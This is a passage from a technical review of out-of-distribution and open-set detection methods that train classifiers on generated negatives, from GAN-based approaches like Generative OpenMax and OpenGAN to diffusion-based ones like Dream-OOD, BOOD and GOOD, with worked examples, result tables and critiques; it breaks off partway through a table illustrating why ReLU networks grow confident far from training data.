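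A mixed code can still produce an ordinary digit, so they filter the results. They treat the class with the largest entry, here 2, as the correct label and keep only the images that an ordinary classifier labels as something else. This is a crude test of novelty, because it can keep ordinary digits. The entry for 6 in the code above is almost as large as the entry for 2. If that code produces a clear 6, the classifier correctly labels it 6, and the image goes into the unknown class because the label isn't 2.

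The images that pass the filter become class K+1 for a new classifier. Ge and colleagues then apply OpenMax, an earlier correction by Bendale and Boult. For each class, OpenMax averages the logits of the correctly classified training images and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances from that average. If a test input lies unusually far from the averages, OpenMax lowers its highest logits and adds the difference to the "unknown" output.

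On MNIST digits and on a set of 95 handwritten symbols, 35 of them unknown, the combination identified unknown classes better than OpenMax alone. At the best threshold, it was nearly ten percentage points more accurate on unknown images. On MNIST, using a reject class without the OpenMax correction did about as well as OpenMax, so the generated digits were useful by themselves. A generator trained on the digits 2 to 7 produced shapes like an 8 and a 9.

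The method gave no clear improvement on ImageNet photographs. Some mixtures had unrealistic colours and shapes, and others showed one of the known classes. Ge and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's classes have too few features in common for the generator to separate class from everything else in an image, so mixing codes is little better than mixing pixels.

### Counterfactual images

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, start from a real image and look for the smallest change that takes it out of every known class. They borrow the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who interpreted "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" as a statement about situations where kangaroos have no tails but which otherwise resemble ours as closely as possible.

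Their model has an encoder E, which compresses an image into a code, and a generator G, which turns a code back into an image. They train the two to reproduce the training images and to fool a discriminator. They also train an ordinary classifier, whose logits for an image are c₁ to c_K. To make one counterfactual image they:

1. pick a training image x at random and compute its code E(x)
2. start at z = E(x) and use gradient descent, for a fixed number of steps, to reduce ‖z − E(x)‖² + ln(1 + Σₖ exp(cₖ(G(z))))
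3. decode the final z into an image and label it K+1

The first term keeps the code close to the original. The 1 in the second term is exp(0), for an unknown class whose logit is fixed at 0, so the term is the negative log of that class's probability. It is small only when every known class has a low logit. Lee and colleagues' generator was instead trained to produce images that give an even output across the known classes, which can also happen when their logits are all equally high.

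Take a photograph of a 3 and a classifier of the digits 2 to 7, with a logit of 8 for 3 and −2 for each of the other five. Suppose that the search moves in a straight line, and that each unit of distance lowers the logit for 3 by 10 and leaves the others unchanged. These invented numbers give:

| Distance from E(x) | Logit for 3 | First term | Second term | Total | Probability of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
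| 0 | 8 | 0.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.09 | 5.01 | 5.10 | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.36 | 2.20 | 2.56 | 11% |
| 0.9 | −1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.53 | 49% |
| 1.2 | −4 | 1.44 | 0.53 | 1.97 | 59% |

The total is lowest at a distance of about 0.9, where 3 has a probability of 18% and each other digit about 7%. Beyond that, the distance term grows by more than the second term shrinks. The decoded image should look like a 3 without the features that made it recognisable as one.

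The objective doesn't guarantee this, though. If each unit of distance lowered the logit by only 4, the search would end at an image that the classifier still gave a 78% probability of being a 3, and the image would get the label "unknown" anyway. A badly written 3 can also have a low logit, so a low logit doesn't prove that an image is novel.

Neal and colleagues generated 6,400 such images for each experiment and trained a classifier with a reject class, starting from the weights of the ordinary one. They scored inputs by the reject probability minus the largest known-class probability, which is equivalent to ranking them by s₁ + s₂. They also built their own version of Generative OpenMax, which blends the codes of two training images and keeps the results to which the classifier gives a confidence below 50%. These are the AUROC figures, in percent, averaged over five random choices of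 known classes:

| Dataset | Plain | OpenMax | Generative OpenMax, new version | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| SVHN | 88.6 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 67.5 | 69.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 58.6 |

The counterfactual images gave the best result in every row, and accuracy on the known classes rose slightly. But the gains over plain confidence were only one to two points, and all the methods were weak on photographs of objects. On CIFAR-10, the results varied by about four points depending on which classes were chosen as known.

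A better plain classifier erases these gains. In *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) retrained the plain baseline because they thought the earlier one was hard to optimise. The retrained baseline's area under the open-set classification rate curve was higher than the counterfactual method's AUROC in all five rows, including CIFAR-10 (83.8%) and TinyImageNet (60.8%). That area also requires the correct label, so it can't exceed the AUROC, and the retrained baseline's AUROC must be at least as high. *SphOR* (2025) cites a similar finding by Vaze, that simple improvements in ordinary classifier training can outperform many advanced open-set methods.

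### Reciprocal points and confusing samples

Chen and colleagues' own classifier learns what a class is *not*. Each class k has a *reciprocal point* Pₖ, a learned point in feature space that represents everything outside the class. The reciprocal point for cat stands for all non-cats, and the farther an image's features f lie from it, the more probable "cat" becomes:

p(k|x) = exp(γdₖ) / Σⱼ exp(γdⱼ), with dₖ = ‖f − Pₖ‖²/m − f · Pₖ

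Here m is the number of features and γ is a constant. A second loss penalises a training image if its squared distance from its own class's reciprocal point, divided by m, exceeds a learned limit R. Together, the two losses push the known classes towards the edge of a bounded region and leave its middle for unknown inputs. At test time the score is the largest dₖ.

This much needs no negatives. Chen and colleagues then add a GAN to produce what they call *confusing samples*. The generator raises

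ln D(G(z)) + βH

where H is the entropy of a softmax over the image's distances from the reciprocal points, divided by the number of classes. The first part favours images that resemble the training data, and the second favours images equally far from every reciprocal point. The classifier trains on its usual loss for real images minus βH for generated ones, so it also learns to give the generated images an even output.

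The generator and the classifier therefore both raise the same entropy, so the method shares the main weakness of Lee and colleagues' GAN. Chen and colleagues also say entropy is greatest when an image is close to all the reciprocal points, but it is greatest whenever the distances are equal, even if they are long. The Entropic Open-Set loss has a similar problem.

Training on the generated images did harm at first. Many networks use *batch normalisation*, which rescales features by their mean and variance within each batch of images, and the generated images distorted these statistics for the real ones. Chen and colleagues gave the generated images their own normalisation and followed each update with an extra one on known classes only. These are the FPR95 figures, in percent, for a CIFAR-10 classifier:

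| Training | CIFAR-100 (near) | SVHN (far) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| Lee and colleagues' GAN | 64.2 | 65.3 |
| Reciprocal points only | 53.0 | 46.2 |
| With confusing samples, shared normalisation | 53.7 | 55.3 |
| With confusing samples, separate normalisation | 53.3 | 29.0 |
| The same, with the extra update | 51.5 | 20.9 |

The confusing samples helped greatly with house numbers but hardly at all with CIFAR-100, although the generator was supposed to produce images close to the known classes. The small gain on CIFAR-100 appeared only with the extra update, which the classifier without generated images didn't get, so some of the gain may come from more training on the known classes.

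Most of the improvement on the usual open-set splits also came from the reciprocal points. Without generated images, AUROC was 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on TinyImageNet, and adding the confusing samples raised it to 91.0% and 78.2%. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues report only the version without confusing samples.

### The discriminator as detector

A GAN's discriminator already separates known images from generated ones, so it could serve as the detector itself. Earlier attempts had worked badly. Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, got much better results with two changes. They trained the GAN on features instead of pixels, using the 512 numbers that an ordinary classifier computes just before its logits, and they chose carefully when to stop. The training objective, which the discriminator D raises and the generator G lowers, is

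E_in[ln D(x)] + λₒ E_out[ln(1 − D(x))] + λ_G E_z[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

The middle term uses real outliers, if any are available. Without them (λₒ = 0), the method is an ordinary GAN trained on features, which Kong and Ramanan call OpenGAN-0.

The generator's samples fall outside the known classes only when it fails to imitate them. If the generator were perfect, the discriminator couldn't tell generated data from real data, so a useful discriminator has to come from an earlier point in training. Kong and Ramanan tried the last saved version, or *checkpoint*, and the one with the lowest training error, but neither worked. Over 50 passes through the data, they found no correlation between how well the discriminator recognised generated data and how well it recognised real unknown classes. They solved the problem by testing each checkpoint on a validation set of real outliers and keeping the best.

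Using outliers to select a discriminator weakens the claim that generated negatives are enough. Someone with only known classes could train the same series of discriminators but couldn't tell which ones were good. The outliers supply that information even though they aren't used to compute gradients. A developer who has outliers for validation could also train on them, so the fair comparison is with methods that do, such as Outlier Exposure.

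On splits of a single dataset, OpenGAN-0 reached an AUROC of 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and 90.7% on TinyImageNet, far above the results with counterfactual images. But these scores are also inflated, because Kong and Ramanan chose the best of many checkpoints on the validation set and reported its score on the same data, with the same unknown classes.

Two other experiments avoid this. In one, the known classes were the 200 of TinyImageNet, and the outliers came from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The first column below averages the twelve combinations in which the test outliers came from a different dataset than the outliers used for training or selection. In the other experiment, the detector had to find individual pixels in Cityscapes that belonged to none of 19 known classes, such as those of a stroller. The figures are AUROC in percent, and all the detectors except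 plain confidence work on features:

| Detector | Outliers from other datasets | Cityscapes pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 75.4 | 72.1 |
| Binary detector trained on real outliers | 89.3 | 86.1 |
| OpenGAN-0 (real outliers for selection only) | 98.0 | 70.9 |
| OpenGAN (real outliers in training) | 98.0 | 88.5 |

The first column shows that the validation outliers needn't resemble the test outliers. A checkpoint chosen using house numbers can work on street scenes, and the detector can't learn much about house numbers from a choice among a few dozen checkpoints. Generated features clearly helped, since the binary detector without them did worse. But digits and street scenes look very different from TinyImageNet's photographs. Measuring the distance to the nearest training image in the same feature space, with no outliers, already gave 99.4% on house numbers and 88.4% on average.

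On Cityscapes, OpenGAN-0 did slightly worse than plain confidence, even though its validation images contained the right kind of outlier. Training on real outliers helped, with OpenGAN reaching 76.1% using outliers from only ten training images and 84.9% using outliers from fifty. Adding generated features to the full set of real outliers improved the result by another 2.4 points. Kong and Ramanan warn that a biased validation set could badly hurt a detector's performance in real use.

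### Drones and overlapping classes

Recent applications have returned to the first of these methods. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies drones by their radio signals and aims to detect drone models missing from the training data. Its GAN imitates the known drones without mixing class codes, and the imitations that the classifier mislabels become the unknown class.

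Generative OpenMax retrains the whole network on such negatives, but Gao and colleagues retrain only the final layer. They argue that if the features can change, the network learns to separate generated signals from all real ones, including those of unknown drones. This is the same sort of shortcut as the resizing artefact that Bitterwolf and colleagues found. With 25 types of drone, Gao and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.12% in closed-set and 96.08% in open-set recognition. They tuned the OpenMax correction on validation data to balance the two, which suggests that they too had examples of unknown drones then.

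A GAN that receives only a class label can also generate signals that don't fit the label. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler* (Kulhandjian and Aslanyan, 2026) used GANs to add training examples of known classes, not to create a reject class. On simulated radar data, adding examples from an ordinary conditional GAN lowered accuracy on the known classes from 84.6% to 78.0%. A GAN that took the number of rotors, blade length and rotation speed as inputs, with a penalty for signals that didn't match them, raised accuracy from 84.6% to 91.1%. Simply adding noise and shifts to the data worked about as well, with 91.0% accuracy.

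Neither GAN made unknown drones easy to detect. AUROC was 45.5% with the ordinary GAN and 55.7% with the physics-based one, compared with 45.2% with no added data, so all three were close to guessing. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan emphasise that the classifier trained with the physics-based GAN grouped the unknown drones correctly by type, but the classifier trained without added data grouped them just as well.

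A more basic objection is that generated classes may not resemble the unknown classes that matter. *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2021) observed that samples generated for unseen classes often fall outside the true distribution. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) raises the same doubt and focuses on unknown classes whose features overlap with those of known classes, where a classifier is most likely to be confidently wrong.

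Their alternative takes its negatives from the unlabelled inputs that the system has to classify. They add random noise to the weights of a trained classifier several times and measure how much its average output changes. In their data, the output changes less for unknown inputs than for known ones, so they label the inputs with the smallest changes as unknown. They train a second detector with these inputs as negatives, use it to find more unknown inputs among the rest, and then train a third detector on the enlarged set.

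This avoids the question of whether generated samples are realistic, but it needs a batch of real inputs that already contains unknown classes. Zhao and colleagues also use validation data to set the cut-off and the amount of noise, and these data include a fifth of the samples from each unknown class. The remaining four-fifths form the test set, so the detector was tuned on samples from every unknown class in the test.

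## Generating negatives in feature space and with diffusion models

Generating whole images is an indirect way to train a detector. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 numbers, and the GAN of Lee and colleagues was hard to train even on small images. But a classifier already reduces each image to a few hundred features, and its last layer uses only those features. Kong and Ramanan had moved their GAN from pixels to features. From 2022, several groups dropped adversarial training. Some computed negatives directly in feature space with a sampling rule, while others returned to generating images but used pretrained diffusion models.

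### Sampling unlikely features

*VOS* (Virtual Outlier Synthesis) models the features of each class as a Gaussian. It estimates a mean μₖ for each class k and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes from recent training images. A virtual outlier is a random draw from a class's Gaussian whose density is below a small threshold. In practice, the method draws 10,000 points per class and keeps the least likely one. No image corresponds to this point, but the last layer can still compute logits from it.

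Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, objected that real features may not form a Gaussian cloud. Their rule uses distances instead:

1. Scale the features of every training image to length 1 and measure the distance from each image to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. Keep the images with the largest distances, which probably lie at the edge of the data.
3. Add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to the features of each of these images several times.
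4. Of the resulting points, keep the one farthest from its own k-th nearest neighbour in the training data.

An example with one feature shows the difference, leaving out the scaling, which makes no sense in one dimension. Suppose six photographs of dogs have the values 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, perhaps because three show faces and three show whole bodies. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 4.1. The least likely of 10,000 Gaussian draws typically lies about four standard deviations from the mean, near −11 or 21. The Gaussian's density is highest at 5, where there are no photographs, so the first method never puts a negative in the gap between the two groups.

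The second method can generate a negative in the gap. With k = 2, the values 0, 2, 8 and 10 have the largest distances to their second-nearest neighbours. If noise around 2 gives the candidates 0.8, 2.9 and 4.1, their distances to the second-nearest dog are 0.8, 1.9 and 3.1. The rule keeps the farthest candidate, 4.1, which is in the gap.

The rule always keeps the farthest candidate, even if none is far away. Given the candidates 0.8, 1.3 and 1.7, it would keep 0.8, which lies between two dogs. *OVOR* (2024), which uses the rule for classifiers that learn new classes over time, warns that some of the outliers can lie among the training samples.

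The Gaussian rule has a similar problem when there are many features. With 128 features, a typical draw from a Gaussian lies about 11.3 standard deviations from the mean, because small deviations in many directions add up. The least likely of 10,000 draws lies at about 14. A virtual outlier is only a quarter farther from the mean than an ordinary familiar image, whereas in one dimension it is far outside the cloud.

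### A logistic loss on the energy score

Most of these methods don't ask for a uniform output on negatives. They compute the energy score S(x) = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) and pass it through a small network φ, which turns it into another number, g(x) = φ(S(x)). A high g means that the input is probably familiar. Training adds the following loss, multiplied by a weight β, to the usual cross-entropy:

E_in[ln(1 + exp(−g(x)))] + E_neg[ln(1 + exp(g(x)))]

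This is ordinary logistic regression with two labels, familiar and negative. Tao and colleagues use the same formula but apply φ to the features instead of to the energy score.

The gradient shows how this differs from the uncertainty loss. In the simplest case, φ leaves the score unchanged. The loss on a negative then pushes logit k down with a force of

pₖ / (1 + exp(−S))

compared with pₖ − 1/K for the uncertainty loss. The first expression is positive for every class, so training lowers all the logits, whereas the uncertainty loss lowers some and raises others. These are the forces on the largest logit of a negative in a three-class problem:

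| Logits | Confidence | Energy score | Push from the uncertainty loss | Push from the energy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5) | 33.3% | 6.1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 96.5% | 4.0 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| (−6, −10, −10) | 96.5% | −6.0 | 0.63 | 0.002 |

The first row satisfies the uncertainty loss, and the third satisfies the energy loss, although the predicted label there still has high confidence. The detector therefore has to score inputs by g or the energy rather than by confidence. Ideally, g ranks inputs as a binary detector would.

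*VOS* compared this logistic loss with two alternatives in object detectors, using the same virtual outliers. The known classes were the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a set of labelled photographs, and the unknown objects came from MS-COCO, a similar but larger set. FPR95 was 47.5% with the logistic loss, 49.8% with the older margin-based energy loss and 65.3% with a reject class. For a detector trained on driving scenes, the figures were 44.3%, 54.3% and 53.0%. The comparison didn't include the uncertainty loss, which uses a uniform target, so we can't tell whether an energy loss does better on the same negatives.

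### Results with virtual outliers

On the PASCAL VOC task, *VOS* also compared sources of negatives:

| Negatives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score of a plain detector) | 83.7% |
| Two objects blended pixel by pixel | 61.2–64.0% |
| Images from Lee and colleagues' GAN | 83.7% |
| Gaussian noise in feature space | 86.0% |
| Virtual outliers | 88.7% |
| Real photographs, with Outlier Exposure | 90.2% |

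The GAN images gave no improvement over the energy score of a plain detector. Pure noise in feature space gave almost half the benefit of the virtual outliers, which did nearly as well as real negatives. The description of the experiment is inconsistent about whether training on the GAN images used the energy loss or a uniform target, so the GAN's low score may be partly due to the loss.

On CIFAR-10, virtual outliers lowered mean FPR95 to 24.9%, from 33.0% for the energy score of a plain Wide ResNet, with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit disappeared on larger images. *Dream the Impossible* tested the method on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and reported an FPR95 of 49.0%, compared with 48.7% for the energy score of a plain classifier.

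Tao and colleagues report much lower figures on a different set of 100 ImageNet classes, but they started from CLIP, a large network that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions. After ordinary fine-tuning, CLIP had an FPR95 of 41.9% with plain confidence and 19.3% with the energy score. The Gaussian method reached 19.2%, and the nearest-neighbour method reached 5.8%.

The two methods also used different classification losses. With the nearest-neighbour method's classification loss, the Gaussian method's FPR95 fell to 15.1%, so the sampling rule accounted for about nine points of the difference. The classification loss mattered at least as much, since replacing it with ordinary cross-entropy raised the nearest-neighbour method's FPR95 from 5.8% to 17.9%. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the two sampling rules performed almost equally, each with an AUROC of 91.2%.

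Without CLIP, the nearest-neighbour rule was much less reliable. With a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100, *Dream the Impossible* reported an FPR95 of 9.0% on textures but 53.8% on species photographs from iNaturalist, where a plain classifier had 31.8%. Accuracy also fell by two points.

### Turning features into images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, each image x₀ is mixed with random noise ε:

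xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

As the step number t rises, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, until almost nothing of the image remains. The network learns to predict the noise ε from xₜ. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also take a caption as input, encoded as vectors. Diffusion training avoids the main difficulty of GANs, which is balancing two networks against each other.

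The obvious way to get negatives from such a model is to describe them, but nobody can list everything a classifier might meet. *Dream the Impossible* introduced Dream-OOD, which changes the vector for a known class instead. For the class "hen", it works like this:

1. The diffusion model's text encoder turns "hen" and the other class names into vectors.
2. An image network learns to give each photograph features that point towards the vector of its own class. Photographs and class names now share one space.
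3. The nearest-neighbour rule of Tao and colleagues finds an unlikely point near the edge of the hens.
4. This point, rescaled to the length of the original vector, replaces "hen" in the prompt "A high-quality photo of a hen".
5. Stable Diffusion makes an image from the altered prompt.
6. The classifier trains on 1,000 such images per class, 100,000 in total, with the energy loss.

The noise variance σ² in step 3 controls how far the generated images depart from their class. As it rises, images generated from "jellyfish" or "ladybug" gradually stop showing a jellyfish or a ladybug. Too much noise produces negatives that are easy to reject, so the classifier learns little from them.

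On CIFAR-100, mean FPR95 fell from 80.2% for a plain classifier to 40.3%. Simpler ways of making the images did nearly as well. Adding random noise directly to the class vectors gave 45.3%, and averaging the vectors of two classes gave 43.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on realistic images of some kind, and the sampling rule added a few points. Prompting with the names of 900 other ImageNet classes gave 49.9%, the worst of the four alternatives, even though those images show real unknown classes.

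### Crossing a decision boundary

In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) expected the most useful negatives to be near the boundary between two classes, and an unlikely feature vector needn't be near one. They kept the shared space and the diffusion model but replaced the sampling rule with one borrowed from adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that change a classifier's prediction.

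Starting from the features z of a training image, each step raises the classification loss l for the correct label y:

z ← z + 0.015 · sign(∇l(z, y))

Liao and colleagues change an image's features in steps, each moving every feature by 0.015 in whichever direction makes the correct label less likely. They use the number of steps until the predicted label changes as a measure of distance to the decision boundary. They keep the 5% of images that need the fewest steps, push their features across the boundary and two steps beyond it, and decode the results into images.

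These are the FPR95 figures, in percent, for CIFAR-100:

| Test set | Plain confidence | Nearest-neighbour features | Dream-OOD | BOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 87.4 | 11.1 | 58.8 | 5.4 |
| Places365 scenes | 81.7 | 79.1 | 70.9 | 40.6 |
| LSUN scenes | 76.4 | 56.3 | 24.3 | 2.1 |
| iSUN scenes | 76.0 | 51.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Textures | 79.4 | 35.2 | 46.6 | 5.1 |
| Mean | 80.2 | 46.7 | 40.3 | 10.7 |

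Dream-OOD accepts 1% of iSUN but 71% of Places365, which is suspicious because both contain photographs of scenes. The classifier may be recognising traces of resizing. Stable Diffusion makes 512 × 512 pixel images, which have to be shrunk to 32 × 32 for a CIFAR classifier, and shrunken test photographs may carry similar traces. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that resizing alone could mislead a detector in this way.

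BOOD works much better when it starts from images near the boundary. With randomly chosen images, its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 10.7% to 44.3%, slightly worse than Dream-OOD's. When Liao and colleagues chose images near the boundary but decoded their features without pushing them across, FPR95 rose to 99.6%. The negatives then showed the known classes, so the detector learned to reject familiar images.

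The boundary in this method separates known classes from one another, so a negative generated beyond the boundary of "hen" could simply show another known class. Liao and colleagues found that extra steps did turn some images into other classes, and that two steps beyond the boundary worked best. The gain over Dream-OOD was also much smaller on ImageNet-100, with 35.4% compared with Dream-OOD's 38.8%.

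Both methods are slow, each taking about 17 hours on CIFAR-100, including 7.5 hours to generate images. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with virtual outliers on ImageNet-100 in half an hour, though the hardware may have differed.

### Steering the diffusion model

*GOOD* adjusts the image while the diffusion model is removing noise, rather than changing the class vector, because a small change to the vector can alter the image a lot or hardly at all. It begins with an ordinary prompt for a known class, so the image starts close to the familiar data. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the finished image, and an ordinary classifier scores the estimate. The method then shifts the image slightly in the direction that makes it less familiar.

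The method generates separate sets of images using two measures of familiarity. For one set, the shift lowers the classifier's energy score, and for the other, it increases the distance to the k-th nearest training image in feature space. For a hen, the changes tend to affect the comb, feathers and claws. Small shifts produce images too similar to hens and large ones produce obvious negatives, so the method combines 25 settings of two step sizes. It needs about 23,000 images, less than a quarter as many as Dream-OOD or BOOD.

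These are the FPR95 percentages for ResNet-34 classifiers on ImageNet-100. ReAct, which caps unusually large features, and the neighbour distance are scores computed from a plain classifier, so they need no negatives.

| Method | iNaturalist species | Places scenes | SUN scenes | Textures | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 31.8 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 65.8 | 48.1 |
| ReAct | 22.4 | 45.1 | 37.9 | 59.3 | 41.2 |
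| Neighbour distance | 28.7 | 65.8 | 58.1 | 12.9 | 41.4 |
| Gaussian features | 43.0 | 47.6 | 39.4 | 66.1 | 49.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour features | 53.8 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 9.0 | 44.0 |
| Dream-OOD | 24.1 | 39.9 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 38.8 |
| BOOD | 18.3 | 33.3 | 37.9 | 51.9 | 35.4 |
| GOOD | 9.2 | 24.8 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 17.7 |

Most of GOOD's lead comes from a new score rather than from its negatives. With the energy score alone, its mean FPR95 was 30.8%, still the lowest in the table but only 4.6 points lower than BOOD's. Using only one of the two kinds of guidance gave 32.2% or 32.9%, depending on which was used.

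The new score is a weighted average of the energy (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and the neighbour distance D:

w · D + (1 − w) · energy, with w = 1 − exp(−a · KL(q_test‖q_ID))

Here q_test and q_ID are the distributions of neighbour distances in the test set and in a held-out set of familiar images, and a is a constant. If the test set as a whole looks unusual in feature space, the score relies more on D. This needs a batch of test inputs, which a system that receives one image at a time doesn't have. The other methods in the table don't use information about the test set as a whole.

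On CIFAR-100, GOOD reached an FPR95 of 25.7% with a diffusion model that makes 512 × 512 images and 19.5% with one that makes 128 × 128 images. The comparison left out BOOD, which reached 10.7%, but the final figures aren't comparable because GOOD started from a much better plain classifier, with an FPR95 of 48.3% instead of the 80.2% in the Dream-OOD and BOOD experiments. On Places365, negatives from the larger diffusion model gave no benefit, with an FPR95 of 65.9% against 65.2% for the plain classifier.

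### Directions in which a class hardly varies

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, returned to feature space, which avoids the cost of making images. Like Vernekar and colleagues with their off-manifold negatives, they look for directions in which the familiar data hardly vary. For each class, they find the directions that account for 90% of the variance in the features and set them aside. They start at the class mean and move along one of the remaining directions, v:

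z = μ + αv

The method uses held-out familiar images to decide how far z should be from the class mean. It computes each image's squared distance from the class mean, measured in units of the spread in each direction, and takes the 95th and 99th percentiles of these distances. A binary search finds the two values of α at which z's distance matches these percentiles, and the method picks a random α between them.

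Suppose a class has two independent Gaussian features, one with a standard deviation of 2 and the other of 0.2. The percentiles of the squared distance are then 5.99 and 9.21, which correspond to 2.45 and 3.03 standard deviations. The negatives therefore lie between 0.49 and 0.61 from the mean along the narrow direction. A point that far from the mean along the wide direction would be typical of the class. This rule puts the deviation where the class varies least, whereas the Gaussian rule of *VOS* spreads it over all the features.

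The loss is also different. It compares a familiar image with a negative and is zero once the negative's energy (the energy score with its sign reversed) exceeds the familiar image's by a margin. This margin adapts to the spread of energies in the batch. The printed formula lacks the minus sign, which is probably a misprint, because leaving it out would reverse the training.

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested the method mainly on unfamiliar images from the same field as the known classes. These are the AUROC figures, in percent. The last column is the average of five further runs with different random seeds, which they report only for their own method:

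| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | Plain | Gaussian features | Dream-OOD | Low-variance directions | Same, five-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each in its own colour | the same digits in other colours | 85.6 | 94.7 | 96.0 | 99.5 | 92.9 |
| Ten dog breeds | five other breeds | 88.4 | 99.3 | 79.0 | 99.6 | 97.4 |
| Intact industrial parts | defective parts | 94.9 | 80.4 | 94.7 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
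| Five stages of diabetic eye disease | other eye diseases | 69.7 | 70.5 | 73.4 | 79.2 | 76.6 |

In every row, the main result beats the three other methods shown, but the five-run mean beats them only in the last two rows. For coloured digits and dogs, the mean falls below the Gaussian method's single figure. The dog test also contains only 100 photographs of known breeds. Recolouring a digit doesn't change its class, so the first row tests for covariate shift rather than for unknown classes.

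The advantage disappears on more familiar datasets. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 87.1% with the Gaussian outliers, 83.6% with the new outliers and the same logistic loss, and 82.5% with both the new outliers and the new loss. On ImageNet-100, where both methods started from a network pretrained on all of ImageNet, AUROC was 94.3% for the new method and 94.1% for the Gaussian one.

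### Knowledge from the generator's own training

*Dream the Impossible* describes Dream-OOD as needing only the familiar images and their class names. But the method uses Stable Diffusion, which was trained on about five billion captioned images from the web, very likely including house numbers, street scenes, plants and most of the other things in the test sets. The generator may therefore have already learned the unknown classes, even though the researchers never give it the test images. The same concern applies to CLIP in the experiments of Tao and colleagues.

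A developer who is allowed to use a model trained on billions of web images could also train on web images directly, so real negatives are the natural comparison. The main comparisons in *Dream the Impossible*, *BOOD* and *GOOD* don't include a classifier trained on real negatives. *VOS* made this comparison, and real negatives did slightly better.

The generator's training data also limit which images it can generate. On textures, Dream-OOD and BOOD accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images, while a detector using a plain classifier's neighbour distance accepted 13%. *GOOD* attributes this to Stable Diffusion's training data, which make it hard to generate images with texture-like features. Liao and colleagues expect similar problems with any data that differ greatly from the diffusion model's training data, which could include medical scans.

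For text classifiers, a language model can write the negatives, as in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025). This avoids a problem with using GANs for text, which is that a generator can't change a word slightly the way it can make a pixel slightly darker. For example, a developer could prompt the model for customer messages that fit none of a help desk's categories. But the prompt then has to describe unfamiliar inputs in words, which Dream-OOD was designed to avoid, and in its experiments naming other classes gave the least useful images. The language model's training data probably also covers many of the topics that a test would treat as unknown.

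## High confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the classifier's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. The proof requires almost no assumptions about the training, so it also covers classifiers trained with the uncertainty loss. This contradicts Lee and colleagues' hope that uncertainty taught at the edge of the familiar data would spread outwards.

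### Why confidence rises along a straight line

A *rectified linear unit* (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies this function. The unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to the sum including the constant. As long as the same units stay on, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

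The pattern of on and off units divides the space of possible inputs into regions. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The proof uses both facts:

1. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves away from the origin in a straight line.
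2. This line can't leave a region and come back, because convexity would put everything between the two visits in the region too. With finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are constants. As α grows, the logit changes at the fixed rate vₖ · x.
4. Let c be the class with the highest rate. Its lead over any other class j is α(v_c · x − vⱼ · x) + a_c − aⱼ, which grows without limit.
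5. The confidence is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), with the sum over all the other classes. As the leads grow, it approaches 1.

Step 4 fails if two classes tie for the highest rate. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have the same v in any region, which limits ties to a negligible share of directions. They know of no way to make training produce ties.

A classifier with a single input number x shows what this means for negatives. Suppose the dogs are near x = 2, the cats near x = −2, and the negatives at 6 and −6. For positive x, let dog's logit exceed cat's by

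2 · max(0, x) − 3 · max(0, x − 2)

| Input x | Dog's lead over cat | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a dog) | 4 | dog | 98.2% |
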